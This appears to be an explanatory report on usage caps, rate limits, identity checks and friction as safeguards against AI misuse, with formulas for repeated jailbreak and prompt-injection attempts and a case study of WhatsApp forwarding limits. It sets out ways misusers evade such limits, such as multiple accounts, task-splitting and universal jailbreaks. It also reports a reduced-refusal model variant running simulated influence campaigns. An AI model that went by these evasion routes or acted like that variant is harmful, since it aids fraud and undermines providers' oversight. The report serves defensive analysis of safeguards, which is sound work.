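# Usage Caps and Deliberate Friction as Safeguards Against AI Misuse

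## What are usage caps and friction, and why would they limit AI misuse?

Usage caps limit how much a person can use an AI model, and deliberate friction limits how easily they can use it. Providers usually apply both without judging the content of any particular request. A familiar example is the notice telling a subscriber to come back in a few hours. Misuse means using an AI model to cause harm, such as fraud, intrusion into computers or sexual images made without consent. A safeguard is any measure a provider takes to make misuse harder, rarer or less damaging. Companies had reasons for limiting use that had little to do with misuse, so how well their limits work as safeguards is an open question.

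Suppose someone wants several thousand fraudulent messages, each worded a little differently, and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to write them. The requests look like ordinary customer correspondence, so the model complies. The person begins by using a program to send requests through the API, the interface that software uses to reach a model. Soon some requests fail because they exceed a rate limit, a ceiling on requests or tokens in a short period such as a minute. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that companies use to measure and bill model use. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the API answers excess requests with an error and, in most cases, a number of seconds to wait.

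The person then buys a subscription and carries on in the chat window. After a while they see the warning "Approaching weekly limit", which is listed in Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*. The warning concerns how much they have used Claude, not what they have written. They then reach the weekly limit itself. This is a usage cap, or quota, which is a ceiling on total use over a longer period, such as a day, week or month. Finally, the person may be asked for a passport or other government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes such checks for certain capabilities and as part of routine integrity checks. Identity verification ties an account to a real person or organisation through documents, payment or other proof. Banks call it "know your customer".

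Few users would encounter all four measures, but each exists today. The warning is an example of friction, which is a deliberate delay, prompt or other extra step that makes an action take more time or effort without forbidding it. The document check resembles measures that make each attempt use up money, computation, human work or a scarce credential, but only partly, because one passport can open an account that then sends many requests.

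### How a rate limiter works

Anthropic limits requests with an algorithm called the token bucket. (These "tokens" are permits, not tokens of text.) The bucket holds at most B permits and refills at r permits per second. Each request uses one permit, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If b permits remain after one request and the next arrives t seconds later, the bucket then holds b + rt permits, up to the maximum of B.

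With B = 5 and r = 1, a short run looks like this:

| Time | Units in the bucket | Requests arriving | Accepted | Refused | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 s | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 s | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At 20 seconds the refill would have brought the level to 16, but the bucket holds only 5, so a user cannot save up more than 5 permits by waiting. Over any stretch of T seconds, the limiter accepts at most B + rT requests. That bound is tight over a second but very loose over a day. In this example, a program that sends one request every second is never refused and gets 86,400 answers in 24 hours. The token bucket limits bursts but barely restricts a patient user, so a provider that wants to bound total use also needs a cap.

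The bucket can also hold tokens of text, so that a longer request drains more of it. The limiter must then account for an answer of unknown length. Anthropic estimates the input tokens at the start of a request, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. According to *Rate limits*, OpenAI counts the larger of two figures, the maximum answer length set by the developer or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. OpenAI also counts failed requests, so a program that keeps resending them has to wait longer.

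Longer caps tend to reset all at once. Anthropic starts its five-hour limit at a subscriber's first message and resets the weekly one at a fixed time assigned to each account. Because the weekly reset time is fixed, someone can use a whole allowance just before it and another just after, which adds up to twice the stated limit within seven days.

### What providers count, and against whom

Requests are the simplest thing to count, but they vary enormously in size, so providers count several things and stop the user at whichever limit comes first. OpenAI's limits include requests and tokens per minute or per day, images per minute and, for some models, minutes of audio. Google limits requests per minute and per day, input tokens per minute, and images for models that generate them. Providers sometimes limit subscribers by time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's guidance in July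 2025 allowed its heaviest subscribers up to 50 five-hour sessions a month.

All of these can be measured in spending. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, or 5.76 million a day, which hardly restricts anyone. But the tier also caps spending at $500 a month, and a customer sending requests at the maximum rate would reach that cap long before the month ended. Google also limits spending over a rolling ten-minute window, to $10 for its first paid tier, and says the purpose is to protect against unexpected charges.

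None of these units measures harm. A thousand tokens of a recipe count the same toward a cap as a thousand tokens of a working attack on a computer network, and someone who needs only one good answer to do harm uses less than a student revising for an exam.

A provider must also decide whose use to count. Anthropic counts API use by organisation, OpenAI by organisation and by project within it, and Google by project, so extra API keys (the passwords that programs use) don't raise the limit. For subscribers, use is counted by account, and Anthropic combines use across its website, desktop program and coding tool. A provider could also count use by payment card, which is harder to replace than an email address, or by network address. However, a whole office or university may share a network address, so limiting it would also block people other than the intended target.

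Whichever subject the provider picks, the limit restricts a person only to the extent that the subject is tied to that person. When limits are set per account, someone who controls ten accounts has ten allowances. Spreading use over many accounts so that each stays under its cap is called multiple-account evasion. Security researchers call the general problem a Sybil attack.

The opposite mismatch arises when thousands of people use an app that one developer has built on a provider's API, because the provider sees them as a single customer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for each of their own users, "to protect against automated and high-volume misuse", and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a similar per-user setting that developers also control in Firebase AI Logic,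 a Google product for app developers.

### Why companies set limits

A provider might limit use because computing capacity is scarce, because limits help it sell more expensive plans, or because it wants to prevent harm. A single limit can have several of these motives, but each motive leads to different behaviour. A company will relax a capacity limit when it gets more chips, and it will relax a revenue limit for anyone who pays.

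Anthropic opens its API documentation by giving two purposes for usage limits, to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and later adds fair sharing and the prevention of accidental overspending. Google lists fair usage, protection against abuse and system performance. OpenAI lists protection against "abuse or misuse", fair access and managing the load on its infrastructure. All three companies mention something that sounds like safety, but OpenAI's example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests to overload it or disrupt service. That is an attack on the provider's servers, unlike the misuse by the fraudster above, who wants the service to run smoothly.

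The counting rules also suggest that the limits are meant to manage computing capacity. For most purposes, Anthropic does not count text it has already processed and stored toward its input limits, so a customer who reuses four fifths of the input can send five times as much. This makes sense as a way to ration computation, because stored text takes little computation to process again, but it would be a strange way to limit harmful outputs. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast a customer's traffic may grow, even when it is well under the ordinary limits. Anthropic exempts batch jobs from that restriction, which can contain 100,000 requests each but can wait until the servers are less busy.

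Subscriptions provide even clearer evidence that usage caps are meant to manage capacity. Anthropic says it may adjust limits "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". When it introduced weekly limits in 2025, it told VentureBeat that people were sharing accounts and reselling access, and that this affected performance for everyone else. In May 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paid plans in the same announcement as a deal with SpaceX for more than 220,000 processors. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* notes that the company had been rationing access before. Gaining more processors would not be a reason to relax a limit meant to hold back misusers.

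The three companies do not list revenue among the reasons for their API limits, though the design of the subscriptions suggests it is one. A Claude subscriber who has switched on "usage credits" can continue past the weekly cap at pay-as-you-go prices until the balance runs out or they reach a monthly spending limit. A fraudster with a profitable scheme could therefore pay to keep going.

The case that a usage limit serves safety is strongest when the limit depends on who the customer is. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raise them as the organisation builds a history, and it describes the low start as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic applied a similar idea to subscribers on 30 October 2026, when it lifted the five-hour limit for verified customers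 of its $200-a-month plan. A Taiwanese report, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), adds that Anthropic verifies these accounts automatically from signals such as account and payment history, to guard against fraud and abuse, and that confirming a phone number is not enough. A low limit for new customers would slow a misuser who has just signed up, which a uniform limit sized for busy software companies would not, although "fraud" in such documents may well mean stolen cards and unpaid bills.

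### Where limits stand among other safeguards

The better-known safeguards are based on content. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller language models, that check requests and answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. Providers can also ban the accounts of people they catch misusing the model, and Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its grounds for a ban.

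A person may rephrase a request until the model stops refusing, but a cap limits how many times they can try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people can get past some classifiers by splitting a malicious task into innocent-looking steps or distributing it across accounts. A cap counts every step, however innocent it looks. It doesn't help when the task is distributed across accounts, and it restricts honest heavy users as much as dishonest ones.

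The Forum's report, which is industry guidance, covers refusal training, classifiers, human review, identity checks and ending users' sessions at some length, but mentions rate limits only in passing. One mention is about restricting what a model can do inside a closed environment, in case the model itself behaves badly. The other is about how many developers test their safeguards, giving the experts who probe them higher rate limits than real adversaries would have to get a cautious estimate of risk. This practice implies that ordinary limits hinder attackers, because otherwise higher limits wouldn't make the test more cautious.

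Company safety policies are more general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found deployment mitigations in all twelve published policies. METR defines these as access and model-level measures against unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities, which is broad enough to include a cap. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model. A cap would help meet such a requirement only if it reduced that risk. The policies concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, so everyday fraud, where volume matters most, is mostly outside their scope.

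### How a limit could reduce misuse

Caps and friction might limit misuse by reducing the number of harmful outputs, giving the provider more time to detect and respond, and leading more people to give up.

The most direct effect of usage caps and friction is to reduce the number of outputs a person can get, and this helps only when the misuse requires many. Mass fraud requires many outputs, as does distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A person who wants one fake image of a classmate needs only a handful of attempts, and no cap that ordinary customers would tolerate could prevent that.

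Slowing a misuser down helps only if someone is monitoring for misuse. Suppose a provider needs D seconds to notice a misuser and close the account. Under a token bucket with capacity B and refill rate r, that person gets at most B + rD answers first, so halving the refill rate lowers the maximum by as much as halving the detection time. Detection can be slow. The Frontier Model Forum describes human review as hard to scale and notes that later analysis of stored logs can reveal patterns that real-time systems miss. Limits can also make detection harder, because sudden surges are relatively easy to spot and a misuser forced to proceed at an even pace may look more like a normal user. The provider can partly make up for this by treating repeated refusals as a warning sign.

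Misusers give up when the evasion cost, meaning the time or money needed to get past the safeguards, exceeds their persistence, meaning how much of either they are willing to spend. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model risk in roughly this way, combining measurements of the effort needed to get around a safeguard with expert estimates of how much time different adversaries would invest. Under this model, a small obstacle could reduce misuse considerably if most misusers are bored or impulsive, but hardly at all if most are running a business. An identity check adds a deterrent that the model leaves out, because someone with the time and a passport may still not want to be traceable.

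When one tool, service or method becomes restricted, misusers may move to another instead of giving up on the harm. This is called displacement. For example, they could switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers or limits. The original provider would then record less misuse on its own service, even though the number of victims stayed the same.

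## Which misuses can a cap prevent, and by how much?

A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. Spam, mass fraud and distillation require many outputs, while other misuse requires only a few, such as a single fake image or dangerous answer. An intermediate group of misusers wants only one result but needs many attempts, because the model usually refuses or gets the task wrong.

### Volume, attempts and single outputs

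In volume misuse, harm rises roughly in proportion to output. Suppose one fraudulent message in 2,000 succeeds (an invented figure). Someone who sends 10,000 messages a day then defrauds five people a day, and a cap of 2,000 messages a day reduces that to one. The reduction is immediate and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fraud or on the fraudster losing patience.

Fraudulent messages are hard to limit with a cap because each one uses few tokens. At 300 tokens each, 10,000 messages come to 3 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows a model 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a narrow hacking exercise. For simulated attacks on whole networks, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens, enough for 333,000 such messages. The comparison is rough because an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) spends many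 of its tokens rereading earlier text, which costs less than writing new text. Still, a cap high enough for a programmer to run an agent all day also allows a great deal of fraud.

A cap hinders distillation more than mass fraud. A fraudster can send one output to everyone, and needs more only when the messages must differ, either to get past spam filters or because victims write back. Distillation always needs many outputs, because a training set must contain many different answers. Caps are one reason large distillation campaigns have used many accounts.

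Spam and propaganda also have to pass through email services and social networks, which have their own limits. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a test of a variant with less training to refuse harmful tasks. Anthropic had it run multi-week influence campaigns on simulated social networks that banned accounts and imposed rate limits. At the hardest setting, its median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, so the obstacles did not stop it. The scores don't measure how much the limits slowed the campaigns, and the campaigns' targets were simulated too. The fully trained versions refused the task.

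Caps can't prevent single-output misuse, such as the sexual images of real women that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

A misuse's category depends partly on the provider's other safeguards. If the model always complies, one request is enough. If refusal training lowers the chance of an answer to 1%, the same misuser may need dozens of attempts, which a cap can limit.

### How much use a network attack requires

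A single attack can take many hours of model use. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI had given the network stronger security controls than an earlier one and had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours.

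These sums fit within ordinary caps. Under a $500 monthly limit like that of Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer could pay for two median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a third would put them $4 over. Google's limit of $10 in any ten minutes would not interrupt a median run, which costs less than $2 per ten minutes on average. Caps of this size could limit how many networks a person attacks in a month, but they would not affect someone with a single target.

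A dollar cap also allows more misuse as models improve. A customer with $500 could afford one median run of GPT-6 Astra but two of its successor. To keep the number of possible attacks constant, a provider would have to keep lowering the cap, while honest customers would expect to get more for their money.

The $168 is better evidence of how little computation an attack on a network can take than of what it costs to break into a company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a customer of the public model would have to get past, so the results do not reflect public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials or internet access. The network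 was also smaller than most corporate ones. An attack on a real company could therefore require much more usage.

A spending cap also doesn't reliably limit the number of attempts, because the price of an attempt varies so much. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At those prices, $500 buys 5 attempts with Opus or 420 with DeepSeek. The cheaper attempts may well be worse, but a misuser who can make hundreds of them doesn't need each one to be good.

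### How the odds grow with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The chance reaches 50% when (0.99)^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 attempts. Someone limited to 10 attempts a day can make the 69th on the seventh day.

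| Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Days at 10 a day | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 70 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 694 | 7 |

If each attempt has a small probability p of success, a person limited to c attempts a day needs about 0.69/(pc) days for even odds of succeeding at least once. Making the model ten times harder to fool therefore delays a misuser about as much as cutting the cap to a tenth, and doing both multiplies the delay by about a hundred. A cap adds almost nothing when one attempt in ten succeeds. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an easier simulated hacking attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, two attempts give slightly better than even odds.

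A daily cap only delays success. Under the formula, the chance of success still approaches certainty over time, unless the misuser gives up or the provider steps in. Few customers would accept a cap of 10 requests a day, but a provider could allow thousands of ordinary requests and only a few that its classifiers flag as suspicious.

### Why real attempts depart from the formula

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, but in practice some requests nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. In the extreme case, a model would always comply with 1% of harmful requests and always refuse the rest, so the average success rate would be 1% whether each request was tried once or a thousand times. Whenever p varies between requests, the average chance of success after n attempts is never higher than the formula gives for the average p. This is because (1 − p)^n, the chance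 that all n attempts fail, is convex in p, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average p.

Experiments fit this pattern. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier researchers found a power law when they repeatedly tried to jailbreak models, or get them to answer requests they should refuse. If S(n) is the share of harmful requests that succeed within n attempts, then −log S(n) is roughly An^(−b), where A and b are constants. Once most requests have succeeded, −log S(n) is close to the share still failing, so making ten times as many attempts divides that share by a fixed number, such as two or three. Under the independence formula, it would instead raise the failure rate to the tenth power, turning 50% into 0.1%.

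Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on repeated attempts, though they concern prompt injection rather than misuse by the account holder. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. The agent's owner pays for the use, so the owner's cap doesn't directly restrict the attacker. The figures can still show how quickly success grows with repetition. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic.

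| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Formula's prediction for the two later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 5.8% and 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 3.9% and 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.0% and 1.5% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, and the gap is widest where there were the most attempts. The formula therefore exaggerates both the danger of unlimited attempts and the benefit of limiting them. It predicts that limiting an attacker to 10 attempts on Opus 4.5 instead of 100 would cut success from 99% to 38%, but the measured rates are 63% and 34%. The benchmark has changed over time, so the Opus 4.5 row is not directly comparable with the others, and rounding makes the predictions for Fable 5.1 very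 approximate.

A tougher test gives clearer evidence that attempts are correlated. Gray Swan, a security firm, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's detection tools switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It actually did so in 18.

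The value of p also depends heavily on the setting, so no single value describes a model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

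Other developers disclose less. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from 2026 found that OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, while Google and Meta published no figures for repeated attempts. OpenAI's single-attempt rates still give a sense of the range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the user tried to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% of the time when instructions were hidden in other material. On a separate set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a misuser would need 1,386 of them for an even chance of at least one success at the 0.05% rate, but only 8 at Astra's 8.5% non-refusal rate. A cap of 100 attempts a day would stretch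 the 1,386 attempts over two weeks but wouldn't delay the 8 at all. Neither rate is the chance that a real-world attack succeeds, and other safeguards may still stop a request that Astra doesn't refuse.

Learning raises the odds of success, since people change their approach after a failure. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The chance of at least one success within 10 attempts is then 43%, compared with 9.6% if each attempt had a 1% chance. It passes 50% on the 12th attempt instead of the 69th, so a misuser making 10 attempts a day would reach that point on the second day. People also share what they learn, so a newcomer may start where someone else left off.

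Providers learn too. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so failed attempts can lower the chance of later ones. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The effect of bans is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a permanent ban with probability q, the chance S of ever succeeding satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S. Solving this gives:

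S = p / (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01) and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban (q = 0.05), the misuser's chance of succeeding before being banned (S) is 17%, instead of near certainty. The cap does not appear in the equation for S because, when every failure carries its own risk of a ban, a cap changes when the misuser succeeds or is caught but not which of the two happens. A cap improves the outcome only when detection is slow.

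### A model of persistence

Whether delay prevents misuse depends on how long people keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each misuse project takes them more than two weeks.

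The calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, begins with persistence. T is the time a misuser invests before stopping, and f_T(t) is its probability density. Next comes the chance that a project succeeds if the misuser invests time t. This takes the form of three curves: p_none(t) if there is no AI assistant, p_pre(t) if there is one without safeguards, and p_post(t) if there is one with safeguards. If misusers begin a projects a year and each success causes damage D, the annual risk is:

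R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over short-lived and long-lived projects. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

The remaining step links p_post to p_pre. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the additional time needed to get past the safeguards for all r requests. Clymer and colleagues then set:

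p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A misuser makes the same progress from r answers with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay that progress by E(r) days. For example, if 20 days of work with an unprotected assistant give a 10% chance of success, and evasion adds 15 days, the misuser reaches that 10% after 35 days. Safeguards reduce risk because some people stop during the extra days.

The printed equation for risk without an assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, where the definitions call for p_none. Taken literally, it would make uplift the difference between a safeguarded assistant and an unprotected one. That difference can never be positive, since safeguards only cause delay, so every safeguarded assistant would seem to add no risk. The paper also defines p_none but never uses it in the equations. The correct version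 must be:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

To estimate E(r), the developer hires a red team, a group paid to get past the safeguards. The team works through harmful requests written by experts, while the developer records how long they take and scores each answer against what an unprotected assistant would give. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. In the main test, the developer tells members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their recorded time. To determine how much to add, a second red team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks, and experts estimate the time for illegal methods the team can't try. A developer could test a usage cap similarly, by adding the waiting time afterward instead of making the red team wait.

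The uplift model rests on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false, although they think developers can make all of them err on the side of caution:

1. Novices cannot succeed in less than two weeks.
2. The number of projects per year is fixed, and their start dates are evenly spread.
3. Projects are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time a project takes.
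5. Misusers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.
6. They want a fixed number of answers per day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open the question of harms that unfold too quickly for the developer to respond. Single-output misuse has both features. If one request is enough, r/Q is close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on E(1), the time needed to get past the safeguards once.

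### Adding a cap to the model

The uplift model has no term for a usage cap, but one is easy to add. The following extension is not in Clymer and colleagues' paper. Suppose the provider allows c requests a day, fewer than the Q that a misuser wants. Collecting r answers now takes r/c days instead of r/Q, so:

p_post(r/c + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The right-hand side stays the same because r answers still bring the same progress. A cap at or above Q changes nothing.

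Suppose a project needs 600 requests and the person behind it would make 30 a day. Suppose also that misusers' persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share who last at least t days is e^(−t/30). These numbers are invented, and the example ignores evasion time for now.

| Cap (requests per day) | Days for 600 requests | Share who last that long |
|---|---|---|
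| 30 or more | 20 | 51% |
| 20 | 30 | 37% |
| 10 | 60 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.8% |

A cap of 10 requests a day reduces the number of people who finish by almost three quarters, as long as they don't open more accounts. Adding evasion time would lower the share who finish both with and without the cap, but the proportional reduction would stay the same, because with an exponential distribution it depends only on the 40 days that the cap adds. For a misuse that needs 5 requests, the same cap extends the work from four hours to half a day, and the share who persist long enough to finish falls only from 99.4% to 98.3%.

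The result depends heavily on the exponential assumption. Suppose instead that three quarters of misusers quit after 10 days and the rest continue for 90. Mean persistence is still 30 days, but the 25% who last 20 days also last 60, so the cap of 10 prevents nothing. Caps work best against people who would give up during the added delay. They do little if misusers are either casual or very determined.

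The example may also overstate how discouraging a cap is. In the uplift model, T is time the misuser spends working, but waiting for an allowance to reset takes little effort. A program can send 10 requests every morning while its owner does something else. Sixty days under a cap may therefore deter a misuser much less than sixty days of work would. A capped user would also have reason to ask for more in each request, contrary to the fifth assumption, and might need far fewer than 600 requests.

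For the slow, large-scale harms that Clymer and colleagues consider, Q may be too low for a cap to matter. In their illustration, experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day, which is well below any cap that a paying customer would tolerate. But failed attempts also count toward a cap. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, three useful answers a day take about 300 attempts, and a daily cap of 100 would limit the misuser to about one. This advantage ends once the misuser finds a universal jailbreak, which works for any request. In the hypothetical deployment, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has found, so if it finds the misuser's jailbreak promptly, the misuser would get about one day's allowance from it.

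## Did limits on message forwarding slow harmful content?

The examples above use invented figures for how long people keep trying, but WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, offers something closer to a real trial. Between 2018 and 2020, it repeatedly reduced how widely users could forward a message, without reading the messages themselves.

### From 256 chats to one

Until July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to more than 250 chats at once, according to Recode's *WhatsApp Will Drastically Limit Forwarding to Stop the Spread of Fake news* (2018). Each chat could be with one person or a group of up to 256. Poynter (2018) linked false rumours spreading in India to roughly a dozen deaths in mob violence since May. WhatsApp responded to the rumours by testing a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, its biggest market, with 200 million users (Fortune, 2018). In India it also removed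 the quick-forward button beside images, video and audio. In January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit to everyone. In a note added to its original announcement, WhatsApp (2018) said the test had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world".

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one hoax blamed the outbreak on 5G phone networks, and MacRumors (2020) connected such stories to suspected arson and vandalism at 20 or more British phone masts. In April 2020, WhatsApp introduced a new limit only for messages that had already been forwarded many times, which users could now forward to just one chat at a time. Facebook adopted a five-chat limit for Messenger later that year, according to Duke Today (2022).

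A limit of five still allows a large audience. If all five chats are full groups that share no members except the sender, forwarding a message once reaches 1,275 other people. Under the limit of 20 it could reach 5,100, and under the original limit about 65,000.

The limits also apply to each act of forwarding rather than to a daily or monthly total, so they add friction but don't cap use. Someone who wants to reach 20 chats can forward the message four times.

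### How WhatsApp counts forwards it cannot read

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the sender and recipients can read a message, and the company can't search its servers for copies of a rumour. Instead, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up when someone forwards it, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to the app. The counter doesn't record who wrote the message or who sent it last. WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* says that the label "Forwarded many times" appears once a message has gone through a chain of five or more chats.

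As described, the counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not the size of the audience. A new message that one person sends directly to a thousand chats arrives with a low count, while a message passed from friend to friend five times gets the label.

The stricter limit affects few messages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analysed about 5.2 million messages sent between October 2023 and June 2024 in 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Users donated the data through a tool designed to remove personal details during upload (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024, *WhatsApp Explorer*). Only 74,037 messages, or about 1.5%, had a forwarding count of five or more.

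A professional fact-checker then examined 2,019 widely forwarded items from the last three months of 2023 and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as political propaganda, together 31% of the items. Another 1,149 were ordinary content such as greetings, advertisements, local news and religious messages. A limit based on the counter therefore leaves nearly all conversation unaffected, but most of the content it slows is harmless.

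### What the company's figures leave out

WhatsApp says total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. About two weeks into the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

Both figures count messages without separating false ones from true ones, which the company could hardly have done because it can't read them. The figures also leave out content that people shared in other ways. If someone saves an image and sends it as a new message, the forwarding count restarts at zero, so the number of "highly forwarded" messages can fall while the number of copies stays the same.

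The 70% drop is also less surprising than it looks, because someone who forwards such a message to one chat instead of five sends 80% fewer copies, even if they are just as keen to share it. WhatsApp had introduced the limit after seeing a "significant increase" in forwarding during the pandemic, and some of that increase might have faded anyway. The figures it released included no comparison group without the limit and no estimate of whether violence or vandalism declined.

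### A simulation of the limits

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, studied how the limits would affect a single piece of content. They joined public groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected messages from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. They tracked images because people usually share them unaltered, and matched copies with a digital fingerprint.

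| Country | Groups | Users | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 |
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 |

Nearly 80% of the roughly 784,000 images appeared only once, but some appeared more than a hundred times. Melo and colleagues drew a network for each country, linking any two groups that shared a member. In all three networks, the average path between connected groups was only about three steps, so a message can cross such a network without many forwards per person.

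They simulated the spread with a susceptible-exposed-infected epidemic model. A susceptible person has not seen the message, an exposed person has received it, and an infected person has shared it. Each sharer could pass the message to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, exposing everyone in them, and each exposed person might then become a sharer. Two parameters, "virality" and "exposition", govern how readily exposed people become sharers, although the paper's definitions of them overlap. Both were 0.1 in the main runs.

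The limits slowed the spread of messages, but highly viral content still reached almost everyone. Exposure grew quickly under every limit, and a message could cover the whole network within 60 rounds. Melo and colleagues report that the limits reduced the speed of spread about tenfold, whatever the virality. In their conclusion, they give a delay of up to a hundredfold for a limit of about five, compared with the original 256. The two figures are compatible if the larger one is the best case, but tenfold is the safer summary.

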